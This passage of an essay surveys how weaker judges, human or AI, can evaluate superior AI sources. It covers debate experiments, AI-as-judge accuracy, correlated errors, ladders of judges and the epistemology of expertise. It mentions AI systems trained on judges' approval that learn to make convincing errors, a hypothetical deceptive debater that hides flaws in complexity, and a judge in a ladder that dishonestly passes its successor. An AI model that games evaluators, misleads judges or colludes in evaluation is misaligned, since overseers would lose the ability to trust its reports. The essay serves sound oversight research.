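Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs that benefited from debate and those that didn't. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic's response. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony.

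The successful judges were therefore using direct justification. A good critic would replace a hard question about the whole solution with an easier one about a single case, by pointing out a grid that the proposed rule didn't fit or giving an input on which the program would fail. The judge might never have found that input itself, but it could work out what the program would do with it.

The results offer less support for dialectical superiority. Both sides normally spoke twice, so the judge could see which objections the other side had answered. But when the researchers removed the second round, the judges that had benefited from debate gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. They had learned nearly all they would from the critic's first objection. A judge that could not check the objections might depend more on the replies, but it would also be easier to mislead.

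Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The critic was free to argue for whichever side it believed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system tries to deceive. Such a system might give an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this risk, but Elasky and colleagues did not test them.

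### Convincing and wrong

An explanation can mislead a judge who doesn't check it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* makes a conceptual case against displayed reasoning. It doesn't claim that the display always makes people defer, but some of the experiments it cites suggest that it can. In one, clinicians saw explanations of an AI system's advice, some of which contradicted known medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

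In another experiment the paper cites, on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople who saw explanations were more inclined to follow the AI system when it was wrong, while experienced doctors were better at resisting. This fits the difference between the judges in the debate experiment. An explanation is useful to people who can compare it with something else they know, such as what the rash looks like, but it mostly just makes other people more confident.

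Training can make the problem worse, because developers often train AI systems to produce answers that a judge approves of. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied AI judges that had no reference answers to compare with. As the systems trained on the judges' approval, the judges often approved more of their answers, but the answers did not become more accurate, because the systems had learned to make more convincing errors. The gap between approval and accuracy was largest where a system was often wrong to begin with, so the danger is greatest with problems at the limit of its ability.

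Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it is judging. A judge that was only told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted about 1%. It could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it had been capable of noticing the errors, but seeing a plausible answer had influenced its calculation.

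Committing first works because a judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only answers that match will accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes, so a judge that is right 93% of the time on such problems will accept at most 7% of the wrong answers.

By the same reasoning, the remedy is of limited use with a superior source. A judge that could solve only 30% of the problems would reject about 70% of the right answers, because they would differ from its own. In Zhou's tests on programming, committing first helped the larger judges but hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Committing first is a form of direct calibration, so it can't take a judge beyond what it already knows. Zhou's tests also used fairly small models, mostly on school mathematics, where answers either match or don't.

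The remedy is still useful between people of similar ability. If the householder asks a third surgeon for an opinion, he should let her examine him before he tells her what the others think.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures how much worse one model judges when a problem is beyond it. The researchers took good answers and had a model insert an error into each, such as changing an instruction to delete inactive accounts into one to delete all accounts. A small model then tried to correct each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the attempt with feedback had succeeded, and asked a larger model which attempt was better.

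The larger model chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have corrected the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it would have needed feedback. Correcting an error and recognising a correction are clearly overlapping skills, but the model could often recognise a correction that it could not have made alone. The errors were artificial and each was confined to one place in the text, so a mistaken assumption that runs through an entire argument would probably be harder to recognise.

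### What the judge needs from the task

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of its puzzles, but it judged them much better with a critic's help. Zhou's judge accepted most of the wrong answers even though it could solve 93% of its problems. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a judge's success depends less on being able to find the answer than on having something specific to check and checking it.

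Some claims are much easier for a weaker judge to check than others. She can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. A wrong proof has at least one step that doesn't follow, and a faulty program has some input on which it fails. One such step or input is enough to refute the claim that the proof or program is correct, and a critic can show it to a judge who would never have found it herself. If no critic finds a flaw, the judge learns something, but how much depends on how good the critics were. A formal proof avoids this uncertainty because a proof checker goes through every step.

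The judge must also know what would count as a right answer. That is easy for factors, harder for the formal version of the 3SUM theorem, and harder still for advice. Suppose a superhuman source recommends a plan for reducing unemployment over the next 20 years. A critic might catch an arithmetic error or a false statistic, and a weaker judge could confirm either. But if the plan depends on a hundred estimates of how people will behave, each a little too optimistic, there may be no single estimate that anyone can show to be wrong.

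The householder's problem is somewhere in between. He can ask each surgeon to name something in the other's advice that he can check. If one tells him that her rival has overlooked a scar from an earlier operation, he can see whether the scar is in his medical notes. But if the surgeons agree about everything in his notes and on his scan, and disagree only about how likely his hernia is to cause trouble, neither can point to anything that would settle the question for him.

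## Who can vouch for a source that exceeds every human expert?

When neither surgeon can point to anything that would settle the question, the householder can still ask other surgeons what they think of the two. He can't judge a surgeon's skill himself, so he relies on people who can.

### Borrowing someone else's judgement

Before a surgeon can practise alone, senior surgeons watch her operate and question her about cases. They know more than she does at that stage, so they can see her mistakes. Her certificate lets a patient who knows nothing about surgery rely on their judgment years later.

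Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners pass a trainee once she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they take to be the basic facts of the field. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the examiners' beliefs. Astrologers, for example, could run a strict and honest examination in astrology. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their credentials.

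So the examiners need support from outside the profession, and Goldman finds it in track records. Once a novice can tell from a surgeon's results that she is an expert, he can infer that the people she trains or vouches for probably know similar things. He should be less confident about them than about her, because some experts teach badly or pass weak trainees. A few experts with visible results can therefore support trust in many others.

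The best surgeons have no seniors to examine them, so their peers do. Lexpert, a legal directory, ranks lawyers by how often other lawyers recommend them. American courts have also relied on peers. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its method had gained general acceptance in its field, and judges still consider general acceptance among other factors.

### When the candidate knows more than the examiners

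Suppose the world's best surgeons write an exam for an AI system that knows more about surgery than they do. A perfect score would show that the system had reached their level on those questions, but not how far it had surpassed them. Where the system was right and the surgeons were wrong, they would mark it down, as Collins marked down the physicists when his own knowledge was out of date.

Human examiners can certify that a system meets a minimum standard, and a patient would want to know that it does. To certify more than that, they have to judge a system that knows more than they do. Like everyone else in that position, they have to rely on its results, on arguments they can check, or on the judgment of another AI system.

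Developers already routinely use AI to judge AI. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes them using the verdicts to compare models, reward models during training and filter artificial training data. An AI judge can be better than any human at grading surgical advice, but someone then has to vouch for the judge. If several AI judges agree, someone also has to work out how strong their agreement is as evidence.

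### What is a second endorsement worth?

Suppose a source affirms a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(endorsement, if true) / P(endorsement, if false) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.

If a source's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5, a judge who started with even odds should now think the claim 82% likely to be true. If a second source is equally accurate and conditionally independent of the first, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to 20.25 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

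But suppose the second source is a disciple who believes whatever the first one says. The disciple has the same record of accuracy as the master, so judged alone he looks equally reliable. Once the judge has heard the master, however, the disciple's endorsement adds no evidence, because he would agree with the master whether the claim was true or false. It multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 82%.

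| What the judge hears | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| A second, from a source that always follows the first | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| A second, from a source that copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |
| A second, from a conditionally independent source | 20.25 to 1 | 95% |

Goldman proves that, in general, a second source's endorsement adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He calls a source that doesn't meet this condition a *non-discriminating reflector*. Even if a source follows the first only 40% of the time, its agreement adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

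A second source can add something if it would have caught some of the first source's mistakes. It can do this by getting its evidence separately, as a second surgeon does when she examines the patient herself, or by starting from the first source's reasons and looking for objections that the first source missed. So a source that has already heard the first opinion may still add something.

Counting opinions can therefore mislead. Suppose five people affirm a claim, but four of them are only repeating the fifth, and two others independently reject it. With the same accuracy rates, each rejection divides the odds by 8. The judge should think the claim only 7% likely to be true, although five of the seven people affirm it.

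The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume experts form their opinions independently. Goldman replied that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. His reply applies more strongly to language models, since developers train them on much of the same text.

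### Can a follower's opinion count?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that a follower's agreement adds nothing. He argues that the principle isn't true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He defends, with qualifications, siding with the larger number of experts.

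A follower can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose the judge doesn't know whether a guru is a good source, with the rates above, or a useless one who affirms half of all claims regardless of truth. If the two are equally likely, the guru's endorsement raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 67%. Now suppose a disciple would follow a good guru 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. Learning that he follows this guru raises the claim's probability further, to 76%, even though he never checks a claim himself.

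The formula allows for this, because the disciple is now somewhat more likely to agree when the claim is true. But it then no longer supports the simple lesson of Goldman's guru example. A disciple can accept every claim uncritically and still have chosen the guru critically. His choice helps the judge only while the judge is unsure how reliable the guru is, and after that more disciples add no evidence.

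Coady also uses economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people decide one after another and can see what others chose. Once the first few agree, a later person may reasonably set her own evidence aside. The hundredth endorsement may then rest on the evidence of the first two or three people.

If twenty companies adopt the same AI judge after careful trials, their choice is some evidence that the judge is good. But an answer the judge approves still has only one endorsement, because all twenty companies rely on the same judge.

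### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own, so using judges from different companies isn't enough to get independent opinions. Popular rankings of language models leave the judge out to stop it from favouring itself, but it can still favour models similar to it. Across nine judges and 39 models, the average correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to that judge was 0.84. Accounting for the models' accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65.

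The researchers also looked into why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, and models with a quite different internal design still seemed to show it. If the trend continues, AI judges on a jury will become more accurate individually but provide less independent evidence.

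Shared mistakes limit what a jury can establish, however large it is. Suppose one false claim in ten fools every AI judge. Unanimous endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at most 10, because all the judges endorse at least 10% of false claims. Starting from even odds, no number of these judges can raise the probability above 91%, while three independent judges with the rates above would reach 99%.

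Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity between models from 2024 and earlier, and the newer evidence is less direct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges from a single family and notes that other researchers have found biases in the same directions in other families. It calls those findings suggestive but no substitute for repeating the experiment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn with less human feedback, warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

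That suggests looking for judges that use different methods as well as judges with different makers. A program that runs the code, a laboratory test and a formal proof checker can all be wrong, but they are unlikely to all be wrong because of the same misleading textbook.

### How much expert checking can an AI judge replace?

If experts can establish the right answers to questions, a developer might hope to pay for a few of those answers and use an AI judge for the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculate how much this can save.

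The AI judge marks a large number of a model's answers. Experts mark a small random sample, which the judge marks too, and the difference between them shows how far the judge is out. The developer corrects the judge's average accordingly:

estimated score = (judge's average on the large set) + (experts' average − judge's average on the small sample).

Suppose the judge approves 86% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 200, it approves 87% and the experts approve 80%. Subtracting that 7-point gap from 86% gives an estimate that experts would approve 79% of the 10,000 answers.

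The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but the estimate still varies by chance, because the experts have marked only 200 answers. How much the judge helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between its verdicts and the truth. At best, it makes each expert mark worth

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

marks. If *ρ*² is 0.9, ten expert marks do the work of 100. If it is 0.5, they do the work of 20.

Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge marks answers correctly no more often than the model answers questions correctly. Such a judge can at most halve the number of expert marks needed, however many answers it marks.

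Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90 times out of 100. A judge that approved every answer would be equally accurate but provide no information. The most useful judge with ten mistakes would reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Even then, only half of its rejections would be correct, *ρ*² would be 0.44, and each expert mark would be worth 1.8 marks.

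A judge needs about 430 checked answers from each source to tell one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. Help from an AI judge no better than either source could reduce this to 215 at best. In experiments on two standard tests, Dorner and colleagues rarely reduced the number by more than half, and did so only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones, which is another case of downward discrimination.

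The proof has several assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong. A slightly weaker version of the result holds when the judge can give intermediate marks.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time.
- The estimate has to be correct on average, and it uses only the marks, with no further model of which questions the judge finds hard.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

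The last assumption matters most. It fails for the factors of a large number but is more plausible for a diagnosis. A developer could also do better by using outside knowledge of the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, includes the judge's rates of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting answers in the estimate. But someone has to know those rates, and the judge may make more mistakes on a superhuman source's answers than on the answers used to measure them.

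If the developer skips the correction, even an accurate judge can badly misjudge sources that know more than it does. Suppose several sources correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge does, plus some others. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge will then rank them in exactly the wrong order, as in the earlier example where everyone missed the hardest questions. Real models fit this pattern less neatly. When Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on a broad multiple-choice test, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their ranking was badly scrambled, though not reversed.

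Even a judge that usually agrees with experts can rank models in the wrong order. If a developer knows only that the judge agrees with experts 85% of the time about each model, it can be sure of the order only for models more than 30 points apart. For models 2 points apart, the agreement would have to be above 99%.

The method also assumes that experts can supply some right answers. If a superhuman source answers questions that no human can check, even at great expense, the method has no expert marks to build on.

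### A ladder of judges

AI judges do best when they are much stronger than the systems they judge, but nobody can build a judge stronger than the strongest system. One possible way around this is for human experts to assess a system slightly better than they are, then have that system assess a slightly better one, and so on up to a system far beyond any human.

Errors build up differently in a ladder of judges than in a jury. Jury members all judge the same claim, so each additional independent member adds evidence. In a ladder, each judge vouches only for the next, so a single bad judgement can undermine everything above it. If each step independently has a 95% chance of succeeding, a ten-step ladder succeeds about 60% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

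A ladder of smaller steps is worth building only if small gaps are much safer than large ones. Suppose a single judge assessing the top system directly would fail half the time, and the developer divides the gap into ten equal steps. If the risk of failure is proportional to the gap, each step fails 5% of the time and the ladder succeeds 60% of the time. Adding more steps never raises that above 61%. But if the risk is proportional to the square of the gap, each step fails 0.5% of the time and the ladder succeeds 95% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that weaker systems supervised stronger ones less successfully as the gap grew.

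At each step, the judge must be able to recognise work better than its own. It can make mistakes if they are random, because these cancel out over many comparisons. A judge that picks the better of two answers 72% of the time will almost certainly pick the better of two systems after several hundred comparisons. But if it consistently prefers confident answers, more comparisons won't correct that bias.

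The judge must also report its findings honestly. A system whose goal was to get its successor approved could pass it even if the successor's work was poor, and the people at the bottom of the ladder might not notice.

Someone also has to test each judge on the work it will mark. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench* that more advanced models give more sophisticated answers, which need stronger judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how well a judge trained on today's models will handle later ones. A judge with an excellent record on last year's systems may be less reliable on newer ones.

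Finally, the standard has to stay the same from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues warn that models and judges that develop together may adapt to each other while the models' performance by independent criteria stagnates or gets worse. Every step would still look like an improvement to the judge below it. People can guard against this by sometimes skipping steps and checking the top system's claims directly, for instance by waiting to see whether its predictions come true.

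### What weak supervisors can teach

Researchers have tested something close to a single step of the ladder, though in training rather than judging. A small model labels a set of questions, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The researchers compare the larger model's score with the score it gets when trained on correct labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) did this in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with two different supervisors of one larger model, Qwen-14B. Guessing would score 50% on these questions.

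| Supervisor | Questions | Supervisor's score | Larger model, taught by supervisor | Larger model, taught with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | science | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 | reading | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | science | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | reading | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% |

The larger model beat its teacher every time, so it didn't simply inherit the teacher's mistakes. But it never came close to its own performance when trained on correct labels. On science questions it closed nearly half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that level. On reading questions it closed only 4% with the weaker teacher and 18% with the stronger one. Using a teacher closer in ability to the larger model helped a lot in reading but, by this measure, not at all in science.

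Lang and colleagues did better by replacing the teacher's answers with the larger model's own on questions the larger model could probably already answer correctly. With GPT-2 as teacher, this raised the science score from 77.9% to 83.3%. To identify the questions it could already answer, they trained the larger model on other questions with known answers to predict when it would be right. They therefore relied partly on the larger model's assessment of itself, and the known answers gave them a reason to trust that assessment.

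Independent errors matter here too. In similar experiments with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more when its mistakes differed from its teacher's. If models are becoming more alike, each model in a ladder may improve the next by less than these results suggest.

### When a community copies its best members

Goldman's solution is to start with experts who have good track records and let them vouch for others. Huang's simulation in *Track Records* shows how this can go wrong even if everyone's record is complete, accurate and public.

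The simulated scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing between six possibilities from never to always. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates her opinion, some more carefully than others. Before each toss she also makes a prediction, and her track record is the average accuracy of her predictions. In one version, scientists use the records to decide who the experts are, but form their opinions only from their own tosses. In the other, each scientist also moves her opinion towards the average opinion of the scientists with the best records. Scientists differ in how much weight they give to others and how many they consult.

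Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the second community's opinions were less accurate on average, even though its weaker members could learn from the stronger ones. The scientists whom others most wanted to consult were also much less likely to be the accurate ones.

Huang traces this to the early rounds, when a good record is mostly luck. The lucky scientists attract followers, and their mistakes spread. As opinions converge, the records also become less useful, because people who believe nearly the same thing make nearly the same predictions. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist believes 70% while another believes 72%. On Huang's scale, where a perfect prediction scores 1, their average scores will eventually differ by 0.0004. Only after about 2,100 tosses would that difference be as large as the typical variation due to chance.

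When everyone holds almost the same opinion, choosing the wrong expert is hardly worse than choosing the right one. But the shared opinion was less accurate than the opinions of scientists who had relied only on their own evidence. An outsider who trusted the most respected members could not have noticed this.

It helped most to have the scientists ignore each other for the first 50 rounds. Their accuracy then improved greatly once they began to consult those with the best records. At that point they recognised experts as well as in the first version, but this ability declined as their opinions converged. Making half the scientists choose advisers at random helped a little. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, because research is expensive and nobody wants to be the one who listens to a bad adviser.

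A related model by Bruner and Holman gave a more hopeful result. In that model, scientists learned slowly whom to trust, saw only the results of people they had consulted, and could change how many people they relied on. So the danger in Huang's model comes from copying early and widely, not from keeping records. Tossing a coin is also far simpler than research, where scientists can exchange evidence and arguments as well as conclusions.

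AI developers could easily reproduce Huang's second community. If one model does well on early tests and other developers train their models on its answers, the models will become more alike, and it will be harder to tell from tests which is best. A developer that wants to use several models as judges has a reason to keep some of them from learning from the others, even if that makes those models slightly worse.

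### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Everything so far assumes that a judge can apply tests such as independence. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices usually can't in a real dispute. He accepts that credentials, agreement, interests and track records are good signs of expertise, but objects that using them to settle a long-running dispute takes the expertise novices lack.

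Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, and their opponents reply that the agreement is groupthink. To judge whether the scientists are independent enough, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Scientists always do so to some extent, since a biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust and nobody can repeat every colleague's experiment. How much reliance is too much varies from field to field, and judging it takes detailed knowledge of the field.

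Levy finds the same difficulty with the other signs of expertise. Both sides of a lasting dispute have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, who sided with the climate sceptics, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side also accuses the other of chasing money or prestige. Track records help us judge simple repairs, but even if new brake pads work, that doesn't show the old ones needed replacing.

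Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert judges a question outside her field, and they generally consider such judgements unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who tries to decide between disputing experts is doing much the same thing with even less preparation. In his view, people use signs of expertise to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university trusts the professors it appoints. People who trust the wrong institutions can therefore check credentials just as carefully and end up further from the truth.

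Levy therefore proposes changing the signs people use to judge sources, rather than changing the people. When trade grew beyond the village, buyers no longer knew the sellers, so societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulations that made it safer to deal with strangers. He wants similar safeguards for knowledge, so that reliable news reaches more people and real experts are more visible than charlatans. He admits this will be hard without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

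The strongest reply is Goldman's account of track records. A novice who can see an expert's results has a reason to trust the expert that doesn't depend on trusting anyone else, and can base further trust on it. Levy answers that in lasting disputes the two sides also disagree about what counts as success, and that when a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. But he thereby concedes that novices have settled many questions by track record and that the hard cases are what is left.

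His own proposal also needs someone to decide which sources deserve a better signal. If ordinary people can't tell who is reliable, they can't tell whether the designers of the signals are reliable either, unless they can see some results for themselves.

Other defenders of novices put less weight on results. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks citizens can already identify reliable experts by quickly searching for their credentials, and that the main difficulty is getting people to do it. Such a search helps against cranks, but it is less help with someone like Seitz. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) agrees with Levy that people can fake the usual signs. But Watson thinks a long-standing consensus that has survived training, independent review and criticism is worth much more than a majority vote. He also suggests that novices judge experts through someone they already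 trust in a neighbouring field.

The householder did this when he asked his family doctor to recommend a surgeon. She sees the patients after their operations, though she isn't a surgeon herself. She could help him in the same way with an AI system if she had used it for a year and seen which of its diagnoses turned out to be right. Watson's suggestion is weaker when two superhuman systems disagree about something whose outcome no doctor has seen. He says that when those best placed to know disagree, everyone else should suspend judgement. The householder can suspend judgement about the medicine, but he still has to decide whether to have the operation.
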